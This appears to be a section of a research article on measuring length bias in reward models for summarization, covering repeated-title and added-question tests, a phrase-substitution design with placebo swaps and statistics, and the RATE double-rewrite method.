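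Two of these tests add words without adding information about the post. One repeats the title, so the summary of a post titled "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?" would be those eight words twice. The larger reward model scored the repeated title higher in 41.6% of pairs, and the smaller one did so in 15.4%.

The other test adds "What should I do?" to summaries from r/tifu, a Reddit forum where people describe their own embarrassing mistakes. The writers are not asking for advice, so the question misrepresents the post. Here the smaller model did worse, scoring the version with the question higher in 65.7% of pairs, against 25.5% for the larger one.

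If model size changed only how much the model rewarded length, a larger model should have done better on both tests or worse on both. So the results must depend partly on which words were added. The training data may explain the result for the added question. Most of the posts come from sections where people ask for advice, especially about relationships, and only 6.6% come from r/tifu. A good summary of a relationship post often ends with the writer's question, so a reward model that learned to reward a closing question would usually be right, but wrong on r/tifu.

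To avoid this mistake, a reward model has to recognise that the question doesn't fit the post. The larger model was also better at detecting reversed roles and shuffled sentences, which depend on how parts of a text relate rather than on which words it contains. The same ability may explain its advantage on the added question. The smaller model's result can't be attributed to length alone, because the test didn't include a comparison with four extra words that don't form a question.

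The repeated title is harder to explain, since anyone can see the fault without reading the post. The larger model may give more weight to how much of the post a summary seems to cover. Titles are often very short, and labellers tend to rate them poorly as summaries. They gave the title about the boss 2 out of 7 overall and 3 for coverage. Repeating a title makes it about as long as a typical summary, and a reward model might partly treat the extra text as extra coverage.

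The comparisons with sentences copied from the post fit this explanation. When the copied text grew from the first two sentences to the first three, the smaller model favoured the author's summary 8 points less often, and the larger model 17.4 points less often. The larger model also favoured three random sentences more often than the smaller model did. But these pairs support the explanation only indirectly, because a third sentence can add useful information, unlike a second copy of the title.

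The difference may also have little to do with size. OpenAI trained three to ten reward models of each size, with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the one that performed best on validation data. The table compares one model of each size, so it can't separate the effect of size from random variation between training runs.

Huang and colleagues trained four reward models at each of three sizes on the same OpenAI comparisons. Average accuracy on the validation data rose with size, from 62.8% to 66.9% to 68.9%. But in one batch of comparisons, the smallest models were the most accurate, at 77.1%, compared with 70.8% for the medium models and 74.5% for the large ones. So a larger reward model can do worse on a particular kind of pair, even when results are averaged over several runs. Repeated titles are probably rare in the training comparisons, so the labels would do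 little to determine how a reward model scores them, and the scores could easily vary from run to run.

Unlike the human edits, the repeated title needs no labellers as a control, because a higher score for the repeated version is plainly a mistake. But a higher score for the single title is weak evidence against length bias, since a reward model could raise the score for the extra words and lower it more for the obvious repetition. A wordy phrase is a much milder fault, so the penalty for it is less likely to outweigh a small reward for length.

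## Replacing wordy phrases with short equivalents: the test step by step

A phrase-substitution test scores two versions of one summary. One version contains a wordy phrase such as "due to the fact that", and the other has a shorter phrase of equal meaning, such as "because", in the same place. If the wordy version scores higher, and the change of wording itself doesn't explain the difference, the reward model has length bias. No one appears to have published this test for summaries, so the procedure is a design that draws on experiments with other kinds of text. It has six steps:

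1. Compile pairs of phrases that mean the same but differ in length.
2. Find real summaries that contain one phrase of a pair, or insert one where it fits.
3. Swap in the other phrase and leave the rest of the summary alone.
4. Ask people whether the two versions mean the same and whether either is better.
5. Score both versions with the reward model.
6. Average the differences in score, and subtract the effect of placebo swaps, which replace a phrase with an equivalent of the same length.

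Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) came closest to this test in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, which studies why the phrase "rather than" has become so common in research papers. They used four open reward models to score 424 sentences containing the phrase, with and without the "rather than" clause. Because deleting the clause also shortens the sentence, they added a third version, in which a language model replaced the clause with an unrelated kind of clause of the same length, to within one word.

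| Reward model | Gain from the original clause | Gain from the replacement clause | Replacement's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 54% |

More than half of the gain came from having any clause of that length in that position. This still doesn't measure length bias, because a replacement clause adds content as well as words, and a reader may want that content. Replacing "because" with "due to the fact that" adds four words but no content.

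### Choosing the phrases

Few phrases are interchangeable everywhere, so each pair needs a rule about where to use it. The table gives some candidates.

| Wordy phrase | Short phrase | Words saved | Placebo for the wordy phrase | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| due to the fact that | because | 4 | owing to the fact that | after "is" or "was" |
| at this point in time | now | 4 | at this moment in time | where "now" could mean "these days" |
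| a large number of | many | 3 | a great number of | where the exact scale matters |
| in order to | to | 2 | so as to | where "to" could attach to another word |
| is able to | can | 2 | no close match | where "can" could mean "is allowed to" |
| whether or not | whether | 2 | no close match | where it means "regardless of whether" |

Some short equivalents can change a sentence's meaning in ways that are easy to miss. "I need my car in order to work" gives a reason for needing the car, but "I need my car to work" could mean that the car has broken down. In the past tense, "she was able to leave" implies that she left, while "she could leave" may only mean that nothing prevented her. A search-and-replace script would make both mistakes, so someone has to read every pair.

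According to *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025), edited texts used to reveal how a reward model behaves should be grammatical and close to the original, and the edits should vary. The paper measures closeness by counting the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "due to the fact that" to "because" takes five edits, so a higher count would show that something else in the summary had changed. A low count doesn't guarantee the same meaning, though, since changing "can" to "can't" is a single edit.

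The test should also use phrases that people use in this kind of text. A search of the summaries in the TL;DR dataset would show how often each phrase occurs. If a phrase almost never occurs, the reward model has had little chance to learn how labellers react to it, and the score it gives may depend on chance details of its training.

### Making the two versions

Suppose a summary of the beach post is: "I'm nervous because my first ever date is tomorrow and I don't know what to bring." Replacing "because" with "due to the fact that" lengthens it from 16 words to 20 without changing the facts.

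This summary originally had the short phrase, so the edit lengthens it. If a summary already contains a wordy phrase, the edit shortens it instead. People who write "due to the fact that" may differ from other writers, so summaries found by searching for it may not be typical. Inserting the phrase into ordinary summaries avoids this problem but can produce a sentence that nobody would write. Testing both kinds of edit can show whether their results agree.

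Stiennon and colleagues kept summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so a swap that saves four tokens changes the length substantially, by between 8% and 17%. Starting from summaries of at most 44 tokens keeps the lengthened versions within the 48-token limit. Otherwise, a drop in score might reflect the reward model's response to an unusually long summary.

Small editing errors matter too. Deleting a phrase can leave a double space or a lowercase letter at the start of a sentence, and Lamparth and colleagues list redundant whitespace among the features that affect reward models' scores.

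Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made similar pairs on a much larger scale from general chat answers. They had GPT-4o-mini lengthen or shorten the answers without changing the content, by adding or removing filler sentences, redundant expressions and repeated information, paraphrasing the text, or changing its format. They obtained 474,000 variants from 50,000 pairs of answers.

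In one of their examples, the original answer, about a singer's albums, begins "You're right". The version with redundant expressions begins "You are absolutely correct" and adds "indeed" to the next clause. These words lengthen the answer, but they also make it more confident and more emphatic in agreeing with the user. According to Lamparth and colleagues, reward models can favour both. A higher score for the longer version might therefore have nothing to do with length. A fixed list of phrases is less varied than rewriting by a language model, but it is less likely to introduce changes like this.

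### Checking that the versions are equally good

The test assumes that both versions are equally good, which needs its own evidence. Raters should see the two versions in each pair in random order, without knowing which is the original or what the experiment is about. They should answer two questions separately.

Raters are first asked whether the two versions mean the same thing. OpenAI judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, so the question can be whether such a reader would learn anything from one version that the other leaves out. If several raters say yes, the pair should be dropped. Raters are then asked which version is the better summary. If the two are equally good, the raters' choices should split close to 50–50.

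For a split near 50–50, the number of judgements needed for a 95% interval of ±5 points is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 385.$$

This assumes that the judgements are independent. If five raters each judge the same 77 pairs, the 385 judgements contain less information than one judgement each of 385 different pairs, because one odd pair can affect five answers.

Careless raters would also produce an even split. If half the answers are random clicks, a true preference of 60% shows up as only 55%. The raters should therefore also see some pairs with a real difference, such as a summary in which "can" has become "must". Their 50–50 split on the phrase pairs is informative only if they reliably notice these changes.

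Even with careful raters, 385 judgements are enough to rule out large differences in quality but not small ones. An interval from 45% to 55% corresponds, by the Bradley–Terry formula, to reward differences of up to 0.20 in either direction, and a length effect could easily be smaller than that. Narrowing the interval to ±2.5 points takes about 1,540 judgements, and ±1 point takes about 9,600.

Raters may also have good reason to prefer the shorter version, since conciseness is a virtue in a summary. How much they favour it depends on the instructions. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers compared summaries of very different lengths by treating each one's length as its budget and asking which used its budget better. Under that rule the wordy version should lose, because it uses four more tokens to state the same facts. But labellers who care more about information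 than concision may systematically prefer longer summaries, according to the same paper.

The most useful instructions for raters are those the reward model's own labellers followed, because the model should predict those labellers' preferences. The share of raters who choose each version then gives a target for the reward model. If raters choose the short version 55% of the time, an accurate reward model would score it about 0.20 higher, and a model that scored the two versions equally would undervalue conciseness.

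Easier substitutes for this check are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether two answers had the same content, and discarded the variants that failed. It removed less than 1% of the variants that were meant to preserve content. But they had trained it on those same variants, and had labelled each one equivalent because GPT-4o-mini had been instructed to preserve the content. When GPT-4o-mini changed the meaning by mistake, the label was wrong. The low rejection rate therefore mostly shows that the classifier could identify which set of instructions had produced a variant.

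Another substitute is to use texts that people have already rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this for AI judges that compare spoken answers. Among tied pairs in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer, every judge tended to choose the longer answer. This approach requires no editing, but a judge that chooses the longer answer may simply give information more weight than people do.

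### Scoring both versions

The reward model should receive each version in the format used in its training. A model trained on the TL;DR comparisons takes the post followed by the summary. A general reward model for chat takes a user's request and a reply, so the post goes in the request with an instruction to summarise it, and the summary goes in the reply.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she". Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed which version scored higher in 9% to 32% of pairs, depending on the reward model. A phrase swap is a similarly small edit, so a result that appears under only one wording of the request deserves little trust.

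The scores also contain some numerical noise. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical texts using a different batch size, the winner changed in 2% to 20% of the pronoun pairs. The score differences in those pairs were often so small that rounding could reverse them. Scoring every summary twice would show how large a difference must be to exceed this noise, and keeping the batch size fixed would prevent the two versions from being processed differently.

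For each summary, the basic measurement is

$$d=r(x,y_{\text{long}})-r(x,y_{\text{short}}),$$

where $x$ is the post. Taking the difference within each pair removes everything that the two versions share, including how good the summary is and how easy the post is to summarise. The average of $d$ is the raw effect of using the wordy phrase.

How often $d$ is positive is worth reporting alongside its average. Reward models have arbitrary scales. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the average size of the gap between pronouns for each occupation was about 27 on one model and 0.002 on another. These figures are in different units, so they don't show which model is more biased. The share of pairs in which one version scores higher does not depend on the units. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that adding the replacement clause raised the Llama model's score by 1.33 on average, more than twice the gain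 for the smallest Qwen model. But it raised the score in only 64% of sentences on the Llama model, compared with 76% on the Qwen model.

Similarly, a difference in reward converts to a predicted preference only for models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, whose scores represent log odds. Kim and colleagues trained their reward models with a different loss, which is zero once the chosen answer scores at least 0.5 above the other. A difference of 0.10 on such a model does not correspond to any particular probability.

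Their measure of length bias was also different. They started with two different answers, adjusted the length of one, and counted how often the reward model's preference flipped. They classed a pair as biased if more than half of its variants caused a flip, which happened in 47% of pairs. This is a natural way to find faulty training examples, but as a measure of the length effect, the flip count depends heavily on how close the two answers' scores were to begin with. If removing a phrase lowers a summary's score by 0.10, the summary will fall below one that was 0.05 behind but stay above one that was 0.50 behind. The length effect is 0.10 in both cases, and $d$ measures it directly.

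### Placebo swaps and swaps in both directions

If every summary in the test originally contained the wordy phrase, the short version is always the edited one. Edited sentences may read a little less naturally, and if the reward model scores them lower for that reason, the long version will score higher even without length bias.

A placebo swap estimates how much editing itself lowers the score. Replacing "due to the fact that" with "owing to the fact that" edits the sentence but keeps its length. If the original scores 0.02 higher than the placebo version on average, then about 0.02 of the main difference is probably due to editing.

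Swapping in both directions gives a second estimate. Let $L$ be the effect of length and $e$ the advantage of original wording over edited wording. The average difference between the long and short versions is then

$$d_{\text{shortening}}=L+e,\qquad d_{\text{lengthening}}=L-e.$$

The average of the two is $L$, and half the gap between them is $e$. This works only if editing lowers the reward about equally in both directions. It may not, since inserting "due to the fact that" into a casual sentence is more likely to sound wrong than removing it from a formal one. If $e$ calculated this way is far from the placebo effect, one of the assumptions has failed.

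Placebo versions need the same quality check as the others. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) studied a different problem, whether a language model writes less if someone shortens the record of its earlier reasoning. Shortening the record cut the later text by a median of 39%. As a control, the researchers reworded the record while keeping it within 10% of its original length, and the length of the later text hardly changed (median +0.7%). The rewording still damaged the content, since the model solved 68 of 69 tasks with the original record but only 59 with the reworded one. The researchers therefore concluded that their control did not isolate length.

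A same-length replacement can also fit its sentence badly. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests language models on words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negative context. To make a sentence ungrammatical, the researchers either deleted the negative word or replaced it with one of the same length. Neither method is automatically cleaner, because deletion shortens the sentence, which could raise its score, and replacement could introduce a word that clashes with the rest of the sentence and makes the fault too obvious. The researchers found no sign that the change in length distorted their results for current types of language model.

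For phrase swaps, the placebo should have exactly as many tokens as the original. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark of how reward models respond to altered texts, controlled for length in one analysis by comparing only responses within three tokens of each other. That is a close match for long chat responses, but if a swap saves four tokens, a placebo three tokens shorter than the original would remove most of the effect the test is meant to measure.

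### Register, frequency and other effects of wording

Placebo swaps control for any drop in score caused by editing itself, but wordy phrases differ from short ones in more than length. "Due to the fact that" is more formal than "because". A reward model might score it higher because formal writing often comes from careful writers, or lower because it sounds stiff in a casual Reddit post. The placebo "owing to the fact that" is just as formal, so it can't separate the effect of formality from the effect of length.

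Pairs in which the longer phrase is more casual can separate a preference for length from a preference for formal language. Examples are "put up with" and "tolerate", and "get rid of" and "eliminate". If the longer version scores higher both in these pairs and in pairs where it is more formal, a preference for formal language can't explain the result. If it scores higher only when it is more formal, formality is the better explanation.

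How common a phrase is can also affect its score. Fluent text consists largely of common phrases, so a reward model that has learned to score fluent text higher may score a rare phrase lower, whatever its length. Comparing pairs in which the longer phrase is more common with pairs in which it is rarer would show whether this affects the result.

A replacement can also change the grammar unnoticed. In the pronoun experiment, replacing "she" with "they" sometimes also turned "was" into "were". Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that one reward model chose the "they" version in 71% of pairs where the verb changed and in 50% of the rest, and two others showed a similar gap. Part of the apparent pronoun preference was a response to the verb. Replacing "is able to" with "can" avoids this particular problem but removes a verb ending in every present-tense sentence.

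Length can be measured in words, characters or tokens. "Tolerate" is one word but may be two tokens, depending on how the model's tokeniser splits text. A reward model processes tokens, so length should be counted in tokens, using that model's own tokeniser. The same replacement may remove more tokens for one model than for another.

With enough phrase families, the data can show whether the effect grows with the number of tokens. A simple model is

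$$d=a+b\,k+\text{family effect}+\text{noise},$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens that the swap saves. A family is a set of swaps that use the same pair of phrases. If the reward model credits each extra token, $b$ is positive, and a four-token swap has about twice the effect of a two-token swap. If it merely responds to wordy style, the effect may be the same for both and appear in $a$ instead. The evidence for $b$ is only as good as the choice of phrases, because longer phrases may also be more formal.

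### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. An experimenter finds 200 summaries that contain wordy phrases and replaces each phrase with a short equivalent that saves four tokens. The original scores 0.12 higher on average than the shortened version, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.40. In 200 other summaries, the experimenter replaces a phrase with an equivalent of the same length. The original scores 0.02 higher on average in this group, with the same standard deviation.

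The net effect of length is

$$0.12-0.02=0.10,$$

or 0.025 per token. Treating the two sets as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40^2}{200}+\frac{0.40^2}{200}}=0.04,$$

and the 95% interval is $0.10\pm 1.96\times 0.04$, or about 0.02 to 0.18. If the reward model uses the Bradley–Terry loss, a difference of 0.10 implies that labellers would prefer the long version 52.5% of the time.

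That percentage is easy to confuse with how often the long version scores higher. If the differences follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.40, the long version scores higher in about 62% of pairs, so the experimenter can learn very little from any single swap.

The estimate would probably be more precise if each summary had all three versions. The main difference is the original's score minus the short version's, and the placebo difference is the original's score minus the placebo version's. Subtracting one from the other leaves

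$$(r_{\text{original}}-r_{\text{short}})-(r_{\text{original}}-r_{\text{placebo}})=r_{\text{placebo}}-r_{\text{short}}.$$

The original drops out, leaving a comparison between a long and a short edited version. If the two sets of differences are correlated at 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.04 to 0.028, and the interval narrows to about 0.04 to 0.16.

The choice of phrases could widen the interval. Suppose the 200 swaps come from only ten phrase families, and the true effect varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the same is true of the placebo swaps, the standard error for wordy phrases in general is about 0.077, and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25, so it no longer excludes zero. Collecting ten times as many summaries with the same ten families would reduce the standard error only to 0.068, but spreading the original 200 swaps over forty families would reduce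 it to 0.05. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, can estimate this uncertainty if it resamples whole families.

### Reading the result

The invented result is positive. It would be good evidence that the reward model rewards length alone, given a near-even split among raters, a stable gap across families, and similar results in both directions. The error would be larger if raters favoured the short version. If they chose it 55% of the time, the reward model should have scored it 0.20 higher, so scoring it 0.10 lower would be an error of 0.30.

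Whether an effect of 0.10 matters depends on what else affects the score, such as factual mistakes. Fein and colleagues want verbosity never to outweigh these. If a factual mistake lowers a summary's score by 0.50, then at 0.025 per token it takes 20 extra tokens to make up for it. That is a lot in a summary of at most 48 tokens, but two summaries of similar quality may be only 0.05 apart, so a single wordy phrase could decide which scores higher. How such a reward would affect a policy also depends on the training and on which phrases the policy is likely to write.

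The per-token figure shouldn't be extrapolated to much longer texts. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* found that reward rises almost linearly with length for short responses and more slowly for medium ones, and that the relationship becomes weak and erratic for the longest. If that also holds for the causal effect of length, multiplying 0.025 by the 400 extra tokens of a long essay would greatly exaggerate the effect.

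A null result is one whose interval includes zero, and its meaning depends on how wide the interval is. If the net effect in the example had been zero, the interval would have run from −0.08 to 0.08, which would not rule out an effect of 0.05. Detecting an effect that small four times out of five would take about 1,000 summaries in each set. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance how small an effect would be harmless, and claim no important length bias only if the whole interval falls within that limit.

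A narrow interval around zero can still hide a length bias if a penalty for clumsy phrasing cancels it. The two effects would be hard to separate with one family, but they are unlikely to cancel in every family, so large differences between families would be a warning sign. A null result for phrases also does not rule out a reward for longer additions, such as a closing sentence that repeats the main point. If raters clearly prefer the concise version, the reward model is wrong to score the two versions equally.

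A negative result means that the short version scores higher. If raters also favour it by a similar amount, the reward model has learned to reward conciseness. If raters split evenly, the model may be penalising length itself, as Zhang and colleagues found for automatic scores of translations, or it may be penalising stiff phrases. Pairs such as "put up with" and "tolerate" also help to separate these two explanations, because the longer phrase is the less stiff one. A penalty for length should lower the score of "put up with", but a penalty for stiff language should not.

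## Letting a language model rewrite the text twice

A fixed list of phrases can only test summaries that contain one of the phrases or have a place where one fits. A language model can lengthen or shorten any summary, but it tends to change other things too, such as spelling, formatting and tone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls it intractable to produce a text that differs from another in exactly one respect, and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a method developed by Reber and colleagues, cancels some of the error in such rewrites. It uses a language model to rewrite each text twice, then compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

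### Three estimates of the same effect

RATE estimates an average treatment effect, which for length is the average change in reward when a text goes from short to long. The average can be taken over all the texts, only the originally long ones (the effect on the treated) or only the originally short ones (the effect on the untreated). These averages can differ, because lengthening a short text may change its reward more than shortening a long one. The overall effect is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of texts in each group.

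The simplest estimate of length bias is the length correlation from the first section, which is the average reward of the long texts minus that of the short ones. It compares different texts, so differences in their content can distort it.

Comparing each text with its own rewrite removes most of that problem, because both versions cover the same subject. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else", or the same with "shorter". But this compares a person's writing with GPT-4o's, which tends to have tidier formatting and a slightly formal style. The reward model may respond to those differences.

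Rewriting the text a second time fixes this, because GPT-4o has then written both versions. In the table, $y$ is the original text, $y^{+}$ is a lengthened version, and $y^{+-}$ is $y^{+}$ after shortening. The shortened version is $y^{-}$, and $y^{-+}$ is $y^{-}$ after lengthening.

| Original text | Length effect from one rewrite | Length effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Short | $r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y)$ | $r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{+-})$ |
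| Long | $r(x,y)-r(x,y^{-})$ | $r(x,y^{-+})-r(x,y^{-})$ |

RATE averages the last column, which doesn't use the original text's score. The first rewrite therefore only puts the text into GPT-4o's style, and the second makes the change that RATE measures.

One of the researchers' examples is the question "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" An open reward model called ArmoRM scored it 0.14. GPT-4o lengthened it from 12 words to 26, spelling out "IRL" as "in real life" and "WoW" as "World of Warcraft", and the score fell to 0.12. GPT-4o then shortened it to a question that begins "When did you last compare a real-life Orc" and still gives the game's name in full. This version scored 0.16. The length effect is therefore

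$$0.12-0.14=-0.02$$

with one rewrite, and

$$0.12-0.16=-0.04$$

with two. The final version is almost as short as the original but scores 0.02 higher, perhaps because it has no abbreviations. With one rewrite, that gain hides half of the drop in reward.

The second rewrite leaves some differences in style. The long version has "drew a comparison" where the final one has "compare", because the lengthening made the wording stiffer. The drop of 0.04 could be a penalty for stiff wording, as could a drop when "due to the fact that" replaces "because".

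The correction is easier to check on a property that shouldn't affect the score. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to change whether film reviews began with a vowel. One original began with "Imagine", contained misspellings such as "aer" and "yoru", and scored 0.064. GPT-4o changed the first word to "Picture" and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to 0.096. Changing the first word back to "Imagine" gave 0.095. If the original is compared with the first rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 0.032, but that difference comes from the spelling. Comparing the two rewrites with each other reduces the apparent effect to 0.001.

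### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, RATE gives the right answer on average and converges to it as the number of texts grows. They divide a text's properties into three groups. The property being tested is $w$, which for length is 1 if the text is long and 0 if it is short. The group $z$ contains properties that rewriting leaves unchanged, such as language and subject, and $\xi$ contains those that may change by accident, such as spelling and formatting.

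The first assumption is that these accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o lengthens or shortens a text, the new spelling, formatting and so on come from the same distribution:

$$\mathrm{Re}\big(Y(w,z,\xi)\big)\overset{d}{=}Y(w',z,\tilde\xi),\qquad \tilde\xi\sim P_{\mathrm{Re}},$$

where $w'$ is the new length and $P_{\mathrm{Re}}$ is the same for both directions.

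The second assumption is that accidental changes add to the reward separately from length and from the properties that stay fixed:

$$r(x,Y)=r_1(x,w,z)+r_2(x,\xi).$$

Correcting a spelling mistake, for example, has to be worth the same in a long text as in a short one. Under both assumptions, the expected difference between the long and short rewrites is

$$\big[r_1(x,1,z)+\mathbb{E}\,r_2(x,\tilde\xi)\big]-\big[r_1(x,0,z)+\mathbb{E}\,r_2(x,\tilde\xi)\big]=r_1(x,1,z)-r_1(x,0,z).$$

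The two terms for accidental changes are equal, so they cancel and leave only the effect of length.

If the second assumption fails, RATE can still measure the effect of length on texts in GPT-4o's style, but that effect may not apply to the originals. Suppose spelling out abbreviations raises the score of a short question but not of a long one. Lengthening the Orc question would then lower its score by 0.04 in the tidied form, but by only 0.02 in the original wording. For RLHF, the relevant style is the policy's own. A policy that learned from Reddit users' summaries may write less formally than GPT-4o, so length could affect the scores of its summaries differently.

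A failure of the first assumption is more serious. Let $e_{+}$ be what the accidental changes contribute to the reward on average after lengthening, and $e_{-}$ what they contribute after shortening. With a true length effect of $\tau$, RATE gives on average

$$\tau+e_{+}-e_{-}.$$

Using more texts would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Neither would using both short and long originals, because the error has the same sign in both groups. In the phrase-substitution test, by contrast, swapping phrases in both directions cancels the effect of editing, as long as editing lowers the reward equally in each direction.

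He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *RewardExplainer* that a language model can be better at adding a trait to an answer than at removing one. They had a model add traits, such as answering the question before giving context, to some answers and remove them from others. Two AI judges then rated how well each rewrite made the change while preserving everything else. On a scale from 1 to 10, one judge gave additions an average of 9.38 and removals 7.97, and the other gave 9.44 and 8.43. These results are not specific to length, and they don't show how much errors in the rewrites changed the reward.

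### What RATE found about length

Reber and colleagues tested the effect of length using ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to questions that ask for simple explanations. The two kinds of rewrite gave substantially different length effects for ArmoRM. The researchers list eight randomly chosen answers with their scores, four originally short and four originally long, which show how this can happen.

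| Method | Short originals | Long originals | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts minus short texts | – | – | 0.014 |
| One rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Two rewrites | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

With one rewrite, the longer version scored higher for all eight answers. With two rewrites, it scored higher for five, and the average effect of 0.002 was smaller than its standard error of about 0.003. Eight answers are too few to establish that ArmoRM has no length bias, but most of the apparent effect in this sample disappears when GPT-4o writes both versions.

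The second rewrite reverses the sign of the length effect for one answer that the researchers print in full, about why people shake their limbs after stretching. The original has about 71 words, including a garbled clause about opposing muscles, and scores 0.113. GPT-4o expanded it to about 117 words and repaired the clause, which raised the score to 0.127. It then cut the expanded answer to about 56 words, and the score rose to 0.138. Comparing the long version with the original gives a length effect of +0.013, while comparing it with the second rewrite gives −0.011. The negative effect is plausible because most of the extra words in the long version are padding, such as "engaging in an action that helps to ease".

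Reber and colleagues also compared ArmoRM with two other open reward models, FsfairX and OffsetBias. For FsfairX, the plain difference in reward between long and short texts overstated the effect of length, so they suggest that earlier reports may have exaggerated its length bias. OffsetBias was designed to correct several biases in FsfairX. According to RATE estimates, it removed the remaining length bias but introduced a penalty for complex answers. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complex answers.

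These results depend on RATE being accurate, so the researchers tested it on a case where they could assume that length had almost no effect. In place of a reward model, they used a classifier that scores how positive a film review is. Since the classifier is accurate, making a review longer should hardly change its score. They drew samples of about 9,100 reviews in which length was increasingly related to sentiment. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, and in the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The plain comparison showed an increasingly large effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. In a similar test of ArmoRM on 5,148 chat answers, the researchers made helpfulness increasingly related to complexity. RATE's estimate was again stable, although they did not know the true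 effect in this case.

The checks show that a correlation between length and another property in the sample does not bias RATE's estimates. They are less informative about errors that arise when the rewriting itself adds content. A sentence about the film's plot makes a review longer and more informative but not necessarily more positive, so it wouldn't affect a sentiment classifier's score, but it might raise the score from a reward model trained on human preferences. An estimate can be stable across samples and still contain this error. If lengthening always added content that raised the reward by 0.05, the estimate would be about 0.05 too high in every sample.

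### Rewriting a summary

Summaries are a hard case for RATE because they leave out most of their source, so there is always more content to add. The invented reward model from the first section gives one point for each fact from the beach post and ignores length. It gives 3 points to "First date tomorrow at the beach, need tips." A rewriter that can see the post might lengthen this summary by adding the cycling and the festival, which raises the score to 5. If it then cuts those details, the score returns to 3. RATE gives a length effect of 2, although the true effect is zero. The second rewrite can't correct this error, because the extra facts are in the long version and missing from the short one.

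Hiding the post from the rewriter would stop it from copying in facts from the post. Reber and colleagues gave their rewriter only the answer, not the question, for simplicity. Such a rewriter could lengthen the beach summary with harmless padding, such as "would like to ask for some tips", but it could also invent details, such as good weather. A reward model that detects inventions would then lower the score, making length look harmful. Shortening can remove facts whether or not the rewriter has the post.

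The effects for short and long originals need to be reported separately, because RATE measures how the second rewrite changes the reward. For a short original, that rewrite shortens the text and may drop facts, while for a long original it lengthens the text and may add some. Both errors give the longer version more content, so a reward model that rewards content will seem to favour length in both groups.

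Lengthening a text can add content. *RewriteLM* (2023) introduced a benchmark that pairs original texts, averaging 211 words, with reference rewrites. A classifier estimated whether each version followed logically from the other. The shortened references averaged 166 words and got a perfect score in both directions, so the classifier detected nothing lost or added. The elaborated references averaged 378 words. The originals still followed from them, but the score for whether they followed from the originals was only 0.92, which suggests that some elaborations contained new information.

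*Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* (2023) reports an exception to this pattern, using the same kind of scores for messages of about nine words. The elaborated message followed from the original with a score of 0.95, but the original followed from the elaborated message with a score of only 0.80. So elaboration seems to have lost or altered information more often than it added any. Neither benchmark shows how often RATE's rewrites would add facts, because a request to elaborate encourages new detail more than an instruction to change only the length does.

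The size of the length change also matters. Elaborating the short messages multiplied their length by 3.1 on average, while shortening multiplied it by 0.6. A 25-word summary elaborated that much would have about 78 words, well over the 48-token limit in OpenAI's task. RATE treats length as either long or short, so its basic estimate doesn't distinguish five extra words from fifty. A test on summaries should set a target length for each rewrite and record the number of tokens added or removed.

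The model may also answer a question in the text instead of rewriting it. GPT-4o often did this when Reber and colleagues asked it to rewrite answers phrased as questions, and they had to add an instruction not to. Many TL;DR summaries end by asking for advice, so anyone using RATE on them would need the same instruction and would still have to read a sample of the results.

### Adding human judgements

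Asking people to compare the two rewrites shows whether a reward model's preferences differ from readers'. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for answers to 100 questions from users of a chatbot comparison site. GPT-4o lengthened each answer and then shortened the longer version. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers excluded ties and fully split votes. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of the remaining 89 pairs. On average, four open reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs.

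The reward models chose the longer version only ten points more often than an even split, but 26 points more often than people did, because people clearly favoured the shorter one. The human figure comes from 89 pairs and has a standard error of about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The gap shows that the reward models favoured these expansions more than people did, but not that length alone was the reason. In an example pair about the benefits of exercise, the short version has 10 words and lists three benefits. The long one has 41 words and adds jogging, cycling, resistance training, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and an effect on the hormone cortisol. It also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". A reward model could score this version higher for its details or its technical language, though readers might find both unnecessary in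 a short answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that the reward models have a fault, but weaker evidence about its cause. Showing length bias in the strict sense also requires checking that both rewrites contain the same facts. Raters could list the facts in each version of a summary and exclude pairs that don't match. This would leave fewer pairs, and they might be unrepresentative, since summaries that are easy to pad without adding facts may differ from the rest.

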